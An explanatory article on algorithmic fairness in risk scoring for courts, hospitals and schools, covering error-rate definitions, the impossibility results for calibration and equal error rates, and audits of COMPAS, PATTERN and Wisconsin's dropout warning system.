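# Algorithmic fairness in criminal justice, healthcare and education: how bias is found, and what the evidence shows

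## Scores, decisions and the ways bias enters them

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions treat people fairly when institutions use them to make decisions, such as whether to jail a defendant before trial, which patient a doctor should see first, or which student gets extra help. The field draws on computer science, law, economics, medicine and philosophy, and it has no agreed definition of fairness. The entry *Algorithmic Fairness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the disagreement to scholars who never spell out what they think fairness requires.

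These systems are already in wide use. More than 60 percent of Americans live in places whose courts use risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71 percent of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system had predictive models running in their electronic records, and 92 percent of those used them to predict how inpatients would fare, according to official survey figures in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Adoption was 86 percent among hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and 37 percent among independent ones. The Markup reports in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that software for predicting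 dropout or exam results is common in both schools and colleges.

### From past records to a decision

A typical system starts with past records of the people an institution has dealt with, what it knew about them at the time, and what happened to them afterwards. The designers choose one recorded outcome as the label, which the model will predict. The label may differ from the outcome the institution cares about, usually because that outcome is hard to record. The designers then fit a model to the records. The model is a rule that uses the known facts about a new person to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely that person is to have the labelled outcome. Somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the institution flags a person or treats them differently. Finally, the case goes to an official, who can normally overrule the score.

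Judges in New Jersey, Kentucky, Houston and dozens of other places in the United States see scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide on release before trial. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, the project that helps courts adopt the tool, lists nine inputs: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, and seven facts about pending charges, past convictions, past incarceration and missed court dates. One of the tool's labels, or outcomes it predicts, is a new arrest during release. To score its likelihood, software adds up points for seven of the nine inputs and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A second scale rates the likelihood of missing a court date, and a yes-or-no flag marks a raised likelihood of arrest for violence. Each locality sets its own thresholds in a table that matches scores to release conditions. Judges can still make any decision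 the law allows, whatever the scores, according to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which gave schools a score for each student in grades 6 through 9, had the same structure. Its label was graduation within four years of entering high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results. The department also used the student's school and demographic attributes, and The Markup found that the inputs included income and race. The score ran from 0 to 100, and a high score was good, unlike on the PSA. The department rated a student high-risk only if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. Twice a year, schools received a list of students marked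 green, yellow or red, and they decided what to do about those marked red. The department stopped providing the scores in October 2023.

Hospitals in England use a score, NEWS2, that skips part of this chain because a group of experts designed it instead of training a model on a label. Researchers later checked it against deaths and serious deterioration. A nurse records six vital signs and gives each up to three points depending on how far it is from normal, then adds two points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets the thresholds at 5 for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency assessment, but a clinician's concern always overrides a low score.

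The PSA and NEWS2 are simple enough to work out by hand, which is normal for risk tools in criminal justice. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on court risk tools and concluded that most rest on old statistical methods. They could identify only one real-world case of advanced machine learning (software that works out a complicated formula for itself), at Pennsylvania's parole board. One possible reason is that a complicated formula adds little when the inputs are a few facts such as age and criminal record. Models that analyze images, such as faces or medical scans, are newer. So are language models, which are AI systems trained on text to read and write language, such as those behind chatbots. In 2024, 31.5 percent of US hospitals had generative AI of this general kind built into their records system, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative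 AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### Counting the errors

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, releases all of them, and waits to see whom the police arrest again. The numbers here are invented.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 250 of 1,000 people, or 25 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, here 150 of 750, or 20 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool does not flag, here 100 of 250, or 40 percent. Of the 300 people flagged, 150, or 50 percent, have the outcome. If that last share is the same in every group, the tool has predictive parity.

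The 150 wrongly flagged people make up 20 percent of those who stayed out of trouble and 50 percent of those the tool flagged. Only the first figure is the false positive rate, but the two are easily confused, and even the Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines the term with the wrong denominator. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this tool is right about 750 people in 1,000, and so is a tool that never flags anyone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when an outcome is rare, a model can score very well by always predicting that it won't happen. A hospital example shows why it helps to look at each error rate separately. Liu and colleagues report that in one outside check, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, had a false negative rate of 67 percent while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

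Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the court flags people at a lower score, it misses fewer of those who will be rearrested and wrongly flags more of those who won't. Data alone can't settle where to set the threshold, because that depends on how bad each error is, which depends on what the flag leads to. A false positive can put a defendant in jail for weeks. If a flag gets a student tutoring, a false positive costs the school some money, and missing a student who needs help is probably the worse mistake.

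Calibration is a property of the score, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. In Wisconsin, a score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. Calibration would require that Black students and white students with a 60 graduate on time at the same rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias* (Fu, Huang and Singh, 2020) sets out a stricter version, in which that rate must also match the score, so that 60 percent of students with a 60 graduate on time. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally can't have all of these properties at once, even though each sounds like something a fair tool should have. The best-known dispute in the field, over a court score called COMPAS, was between people who had chosen different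 properties.

Some of these calculations also work on human decisions. An outcome test, for example, checks for discrimination by comparing how often decisions about different groups prove justified. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more reliably than its white borrowers, that suggests the bank held minority applicants to a higher standard.

### What "bias" refers to

People use the word "bias" for at least three different things, and a fair amount of disagreement seems to come from sliding between them.

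Sometimes accurate records describe an unequal world. Black Americans have less wealth and lower incomes on average than white Americans, so a lender's model can give them lower scores even if its data contain no errors. This is an example of structural inequity, a lasting disadvantage that institutions and conditions produce for a group, whether or not anyone intends it. In other cases, the records misrepresent the world. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and a model built on arrests will overestimate the residents' risk. Sometimes the tool or the person using it adds a new error. For example, a model fitted to make the fewest mistakes overall will tend to fit the majority group best if it has few records of anyone else.

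The three problems need different remedies. Better measurement can correct a distorted record, and more data on a small group can improve a model that fits it badly. Neither remedy addresses an inequality that the data describe correctly. In that case, the institution has to decide what it ought to do with an accurate prediction. In practice, the three problems occur together. A group's higher arrest rate may partly reflect poverty and partly reflect where police patrol, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributes from arrest records alone.

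### Where it gets in

An obvious source of bias is the label, the outcome a model is built to predict. The PSA predicts arrests, which depend on police activity as well as crime, and a widely used American healthcare score predicted spending when hospitals wanted to know about illness. If the label differs from the outcome of real concern more for one group than for another, the scores will reflect that difference.

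Outcomes can also be missing. The researchers who built the PSA collected 1,515,051 cases but kept only the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. Nobody can know what a detained person would have done if released. This problem, in which an earlier decision hides the outcome for some people, is called selective labels. If judges detained one group more readily than another, the people left in the data are a skewed sample of each group.

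Faulty measurement can distort an input before any model uses it. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of fingertip clip that estimate blood oxygen with light against blood samples from 903 intensive care patients in England. The clips read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, on darker skin than on lighter skin, so they missed low oxygen more often in patients with darker skin and raised fewer false alarms. *The NEWS scoring system* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) adds one point for an oxygen reading of 95% and none for 96%, so an error of one percentage point can give a patient a total of 4 instead of 5, the total that calls for urgent review. The oximeter study tested devices meant for home use, so it's unclear how often this happens on a ward.

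Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove the information about race that its other inputs carry. A recorded fact that stands in for another is called a proxy, and a zip code can be a proxy for race because of housing segregation. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the PSA uses no information on race, ethnicity or geography. But the PSA does use age, and Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones.

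Finally, officials may use the same score differently for different people. The economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a bail recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

### Two claims about algorithms and inequity

One common claim is that algorithms reveal structural inequity. For example, a lending model with no data on race may still recommend far fewer loans to minority applicants. This shows the effect of past injustice in one place, rather than scattered across thousands of loan officers' separate decisions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares such tools to a mirror. The other claim is that algorithms reproduce inequity or make it worse. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that when an institution acts on accurate data about victims of injustice, it can compound the original wrong by carrying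 it into a new area of their lives. In her view, this gives the institution a moral reason not to act on the data, though other reasons can outweigh it.

The claims are compatible, and an old British case that Fu and colleagues describe fits both. A hospital built a program to automate part of medical school admissions, basing it on earlier decisions that had been biased against women and racial minorities, and the program reproduced that bias. Editors at the *British Medical Journal* wrote that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who study law and technology, took a bleaker view, arguing that this kind of automation turns the prejudices of individual decision-makers into a formal rule for every future applicant.

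A tool can reproduce a bias without anyone noticing, and people have to examine its output to find the bias. In a survey by Chang and colleagues, 74 percent of the US hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 said they had checked at least some of the models for bias, and 21 percent did not know whether they had.

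## Mathematical limits on treating groups equally

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in courts, led to two proofs that an imperfect tool generally can't pass every common test of equal treatment when the groups' base rates differ. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The tool's developer replied that its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true, and the proofs show that some conflict was unavoidable because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

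### The conflict in flags

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a tool that either flags a person or doesn't. She asks whether it can have predictive parity and also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in two groups. Her proof makes no assumption about how the tool works. It needs only one equation, which ties together four numbers for any group:

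- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, p × N have the outcome, and the tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of them. Those are the correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; if 60 percent of flags are right, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out:

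FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only factor on the right side of the equation that can differ is p/(1 − p). So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates generally have to differ too.

In an invented example, two groups, Green and Blue, have 1,000 defendants each. Half of the Greens and a quarter of the Blues are rearrested. In both groups, 60 percent of the defendants flagged as high risk are rearrested, and the false negative rate (the share of rearrested defendants who were not flagged) is 40 percent.

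| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 300 | 650 |
| Share of flags that are right | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| False negative rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) |

The equation gives the same answers, 40 percent for the Greens (1 × 2/3 × 0.6) and 13.3 percent for the Blues (1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6). Among people who stay out of trouble, the tool flags Greens three times as often as Blues.

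A court that dislikes this can give up something else. It could lower the Greens' false positive rate to 13.3 percent and keep 60 percent of flags correct, but the tool would then miss 400 of the 500 Greens who are rearrested, up from 200. Or it could require error rates of 40 percent for both groups. The Blues would then have 300 wrong flags and 150 correct ones, so only a third of their flags would be correct. Chouldechova thinks letting the PPV differ may be the best choice in some cases, and a court could do this by setting a different threshold for each group. In the COMPAS data, she found that even small departures from an equal PPV allowed a fairly wide range of error rates.

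The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect. The equation also allows an exception for a tool that misses some people but never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

### The conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. They set three conditions:

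- The score is calibrated in the strict sense, with outcome rates that match the scores in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The last two are versions of equal error rates for a tool that gives scores instead of flags. The model assumes that whoever assigns the scores knows exactly how often people with a given set of recorded facts have the outcome. This assumption is generous, which makes the result stronger, since worse information wouldn't help.

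The proof starts with calibration, which requires the average score in a group to equal its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). For the Greens, with a base rate of 50 percent, this means x = 1 − y. For the Blues, with a base rate of 25 percent, it means 3x = 1 − y. If x and y must be the same for both groups, both equations hold only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation and other solutions exist. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which passes all three tests but is useless because it doesn't distinguish between people.

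Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The argument applies equally to a judge or doctor who estimates risks by hand, and it isn't limited to crime. For example, if more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier will either give skewed estimates for at least one sex or give different average scores to men and women whose true status is the same.

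The result depends on the exact conditions. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition related to calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates. A proof cannot settle whether giving up full calibration matters, because that is a question about fairness.

### Which measure matters

The case for equal error rates starts with how errors affect people. Suppose every flag means 60 days in jail. Greens who wouldn't have been rearrested then serve 24 days on average, and Blues in the same position serve 8. Chouldechova shows that, among people who wouldn't have been rearrested, the gap between groups in average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the harsh and the lenient penalty. These Greens would probably object to the extra jail time even though flags are equally reliable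 for both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument loses its force if a flag brings a helpful service instead of jail.

The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for Greens than for Blues, a judge would have a reason to treat two people with that score differently because of their group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration is the only one of eleven proposed statistical measures that fairness could require. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and assigning those people at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50 percent. These predictions do not seem unfair to anyone because of their room.

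Suppose room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5 percent chance. Room B has 10 people with 60 percent coins and 10 with 40 percent coins. If heads come up in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Now suppose a tool predicts heads for every coin with more than a 50 percent chance. Its false positive rate is 30 percent in room A and 40 percent in room B, its false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent, and its predictions of heads are correct 75 and 60 percent of the time. The rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict. Equal base rates make it possible to equalize these measures, but a fair and accurate tool may still fail to do so.

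Hedden accepts that race is very different from a room, because race has a history of oppression and affects the facts that go into a prediction. He claims only that a requirement of fairness should hold in every fair case, so one counterexample refutes it. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues. They hold that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

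Calibration also has problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and only a perfect tool could be calibrated for all of them. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but women who scored 7 were rearrested about as often as men who scored 5. Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't usually consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring.

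A calibrated score can be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores applicants only by zip code, ignoring their income and credit history. If Black and white borrowers in the same zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with high default rates, much as banks once did through redlining.

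Corbett-Davies and Goel are even more critical of error rates, because these depend heavily on who is in the group. Suppose the police start arresting many more Greens for minor drug offences, which adds 500 defendants, none of whom the tool flags or the police rearrest. The Greens' false positive rate falls from 40 percent to 20 percent, because the same 200 wrong flags are now divided by 1,000 people instead of 500, but the Greens are no better off. The two researchers think a court should make the most accurate risk estimate it can and apply a single threshold to everyone, set by weighing the harm of detention against the benefit of preventing crime. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, the threshold is 50 percent. They allow for exceptions, for instance if detention does more damage in one community than in another.

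In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) takes a position between the two sides. She argues that predictive parity is a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness is usually about what to do. She prefers the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it reflects how an institution weighs the two kinds of mistake. If a court accepts many wrongful detentions to avoid one wrongful release among Greens, but not among Blues, it may care less about the Greens. But the ratio also depends on the base rate, so she treats a difference as grounds for suspicion and not as unfairness in itself. The result also depends on whether one uses counts or rates. Green and Blue pass if one counts people, since each group has as many false positives as false negatives, but fail if one compares the two error rates.

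Both sides accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, though Hedden denies that they are unfair in themselves. They disagree mostly about how strong that evidence is, which depends on facts about the groups that can't be learned from the error rates alone.

### Questions that comparing groups leaves out

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the debate has received too much attention. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it wouldn't follow that courts should use the tool. Jailing people for what they might do is controversial whatever their race. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and detention also harms families and neighbors, whom none of these measures count. He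 accepts unequal error rates as a sign that something may be wrong with the wider system, but he rejects equal rates as a target for designers.

His argument is strongest on the choice of threshold. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. From the answers, Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short jail stay is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, a court could equalize every measure in this section and still detain far too many people of every race.

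### Causal definitions

Another approach is to ask what caused a decision. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* describes counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair only if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. This is close to the everyday idea of discrimination. It requires more than leaving race out of a model, because race may have affected the other inputs. The 2023 rewrite of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) gives the example of college admissions. An applicant's race may have affected their schooling, and through it their test scores, so a causal definition might require that race not influence the admissions decision in that way.

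Other causal definitions compare groups by what would have happened under a different decision. One requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. Nobody can observe this share directly, because those applicants were not admitted.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that one prominent definition of fairness would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of their qualifications.

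The main difficulty is that race isn't a single attribute that one can change while holding everything else fixed. Suppose a bank rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. One could say that because their incomes differ, one can't learn anything about race by comparing them. One could also say that lower income is part of what being Black in the United States involves, so holding income fixed removes some of what one meant to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar argument about sex by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. If a hiring model favors math majors, and society steers men toward math and women away from it, then the model's decisions may depend on sex even though its data don't record it.

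Naftali Weinberger has replied that causal tests can survive this objection if they focus on signals of race that an experimenter can change, such as a name on a form. That seems right, but it narrows the question. Changing a name can show how a decision-maker responds to the name, but not how a lifetime of being treated as Black shaped the rest of the application.

### What the proofs leave open

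The impossibility results don't show that any particular disparity is justified. A company can't defend a gap in false positive rates just by pointing to different base rates, because the size of the gap also depends on how accurate the tool is. If 90 percent of flags were right and the false negative rate were 10 percent in both groups, the false positive rates would be 10 percent for the Greens and 3.3 percent for the Blues. The Greens' rate would still be three times as high, but the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to 7.

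The proofs also take the base rates as given. Court records show who was rearrested, but many people who reoffend are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. She warns that if police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, comparisons of error rates may be misleading.

The effect can be large. Suppose the police catch every Green who reoffends but only two in three Blues who do, whether or not the tool flagged them. If 250 Blues have a recorded rearrest, 375 actually reoffended, including 225 of the 250 who were flagged. An auditor using the arrest records would find perfect predictive parity, with flags right 60 percent of the time for both groups. In fact, flags would be right 90 percent of the time for Blues and 60 percent for Greens, and the Blues' false positive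 rate would be 4 percent rather than the recorded 13.3 percent.

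## Comparing scores with what later happened

The most common way to audit a risk tool is to compare an institution's stored scores with later outcomes and count the errors in each group. Outsiders can do this without knowing the tool's formula if they can get the scores and match them to later records.

Before counting, the auditor has to make several choices that can change the result, including which threshold to use and how long to follow people. A score from 1 to 10 allows nine thresholds, each with different error rates. The length of follow-up matters for PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons, which sorts prisoners into four risk levels. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), 54 percent of men at the highest level had a new arrest or went back to prison within a year of release.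 Within three years, 78 percent had, so the same flags look more accurate after the longer follow-up.

The choice of groups also matters. In the PATTERN data, the three-year figure was 72 percent for all Native American men and 28 percent for all Asian men, so a single figure for "non-white" men would describe neither group well. But a narrow group can be too small to give a reliable error rate. Only one of the 96 Asian women had a new arrest for violence, and the tool had rated her a lower risk, so its official false negative rate for violence among Asian women is 100 percent.

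Finally, how an institution acts on a score can change the outcome. A defendant held in jail can't commit a crime in the community. If a school flags a student and tutoring then helps that student graduate, the flag will look like a false alarm in the audit.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool whose maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. It turns a questionnaire about the defendant into scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

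For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The outcome they measured was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated anyone with a medium or high score as flagged, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. The error counts covered 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

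| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica also used regression, a statistical method, to adjust for differences in age, sex, criminal record, the seriousness of the charge and whether a new arrest followed. After this adjustment, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

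*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) presented these results to the public through pairs of cases. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8 and had no further charges. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and later went to prison for a large theft. Someone could pick pairs that suggest the opposite bias from almost any imperfect tool, so the argument depends on the table.

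In a 37-page critique, Northpointe objected that the reporters had neglected the difference in base rates and had inflated the false positive rates by grouping medium scores with high ones. It also accused them of confusing the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. The tool looked fair by the second measure but not by the first, because the groups had different base rates.

*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* was a second reply, written by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of whom worked for the administrative office of the federal courts. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS, but they thought the bias claim was wrong and might stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. They reanalyzed records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from the same data, using a standard from educational testing that a given score should correspond to the same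 outcome in each group. COMPAS came close to meeting it. Among defendants rated low risk, 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53 and 56 percent at medium risk, and 73 and 75 percent at high risk. Once their model included the score, adding race didn't significantly improve its predictions.

Flores and colleagues also recalculated the error rates counting only high scores as flags. The false positive rate fell from 42 to 14 percent for Black defendants and from 22 to 5 percent for white defendants, which they saw as a reason to distrust the original finding. ProPublica had tried the same threshold and saw the result as confirmation, because Black defendants without a new arrest were now about three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice. Both descriptions are accurate, since the gap shrank from 20 percentage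 points to 9 while the ratio grew. The stricter threshold also missed 62 percent of the Black defendants and 80 percent of the white defendants who did have a new arrest.

Another objection was that Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales for people already convicted, such as those on probation, and not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, that is a serious criticism of the county, more than of ProPublica, which tested the tool on the people the county was using it on.

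In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It cited likelihood ratios of 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The ratio divides the share of rearrested defendants who had a higher score by the share of other defendants who had one. It leaves out each group's overall rate of new arrests, and the original table shows the opposite result (59 percent for white defendants with higher scores, against 63 percent for Black defendants). The ratios do show that a higher score was less informative about Black defendants. Knowing that a Black defendant had one raised the estimated chance of a new arrest from 51 to 63 percent, compared with a rise from 39 to 59 percent for a white defendant.

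The regression has held up less well than the error counts. Young people get much higher COMPAS scores, and Black defendants tend to be younger, so a model that adjusts for age too crudely can attribute an effect of age to race. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out how COMPAS uses age. They looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that nothing else in those people's records had raised it. These scores followed a bent line, although the tool's documentation described a straight one. After subtracting this estimated effect of age, they concluded that COMPAS doesn't necessarily depend on race.

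Rudin and colleagues say the original regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version sorted people into three age bands, but these are also crude, so it may still not adjust properly for age. The team's own reconstruction of COMPAS is inconclusive too, because they had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use. They found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by the error-rate standard. They also noticed defendants with long criminal records and low scores and suspected mistakes in the data, but nobody outside the company could check the calculations.

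In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in data that many researchers had used to test definitions of fairness. He plotted defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The criminal records stopped on April 1, 2016, so a two-year study should have excluded anyone assessed after April 1, 2014. But ProPublica's reporters kept people assessed later if they had a new arrest within two years. This added 998 people to the data, all with new arrests. Removing them lowers the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

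The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, or the racial gap in them, because those rates count only people without a new arrest. It barely changes the false negative rates, but it lowers the share of flagged defendants who were arrested again. With the error rates ProPublica published for all defendants, a base rate of 36.2 percent implies that this share was about 52 percent, not 61 percent, so the tool was less reliable than either side had thought.

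It is unclear how many courts still use COMPAS. Angwin and colleagues listed nine states where judges saw risk assessments at sentencing in 2016, but the list was not limited to COMPAS.

### PATTERN in the federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018, which created PATTERN, requires the US government to audit the tool every year. Prisoners can earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of participation in approved programs. Eligible prisoners can earn 5 more days if PATTERN rates them as minimum or low risk on both its general and violence scores, so a false positive can mean a longer stay in prison.

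The latest audit covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records, using a version of the tool that the prisons adopted in 2022, so the scores couldn't have affected what happened to these people. Everyone in the sample had been released, which also avoids much of the selective labels problem. The table gives results for the general score, with medium and high risk counted as a flag. The outcome is a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

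| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19% | 37% | 72% |
| Black men | 41% | 23% | 66% |
| Hispanic men | 23% | 39% | 66% |
| Native American men | 41% | 25% | 83% |
| Asian men | 12% | 37% | 67% |
| White women | 11% | 64% | 63% |
| Black women | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Hispanic women | 9% | 69% | 57% |
| Native American women | 11% | 64% | 80% |
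| Asian women | 1% | 38% | 91% |

The figures for Native American and Asian women are based on very few cases. Overall, the tool flagged 29 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women who did not reoffend. It failed to flag 30 percent of the men and 64 percent of the women who did.

Under PATTERN, the false positive rate for Black men is about twice that for white men, as it was under COMPAS in Broward County. PATTERN's flags are also less likely to be right for Black men than for white men, so it does worse than COMPAS did on the test that Northpointe preferred. The National Institute of Justice compared people with the same score and found that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have the outcome that PATTERN predicts. The gap between Black and white women was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 points among those released a year earlier. These gaps mean that PATTERN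 overestimates the risk of Black prisoners relative to white ones. Different base rates don't justify the gaps, because a score can be calibrated whatever the base rates are.

Some errors run in the opposite direction. Native American men were 12.5 percentage points more likely to have the outcome than white men with the same score, and 53 percent of Native American men rated minimum or low risk had it. On the violence score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a new arrest for violence than white men with the same score. Correcting both of PATTERN's scores would therefore hurt Black men on the violence score and help them on the other.

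The Justice Department changed PATTERN's thresholds in 2022, which reduced the racial gap in who gets a higher risk rating but did not change the scores. It has also considered using convictions instead of arrests as the outcome PATTERN predicts, since arrests are a flawed record of crime. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists no revalidation of PATTERN after August 2024, although a review is required every year.

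### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Until October 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scored students from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating on time. Each year, the state trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The margin of error was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so students scoring below roughly 75.5 were labeled red (high risk) and those scoring above roughly 81.5 were labeled green (low risk). About 11 percent of students received the red label.

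*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade risk scores of about 215,000 students with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of the students rated low-risk did, against 83 percent of those rated moderate-risk and just under 70 percent of those rated high-risk. The system did sort students by risk, but most of those it rated high-risk still graduated on time, and its scores consistently underestimated students' chances of doing so.

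The scores underestimated both groups' chances of graduating on time, but they were further off for white students. About 80 percent of white students who scored around 35 graduated on time, while non-white students with the same graduation rate scored around 60. Because a lower score meant a higher priority for help, the scores also put white students ahead of non-white students who were equally at risk.

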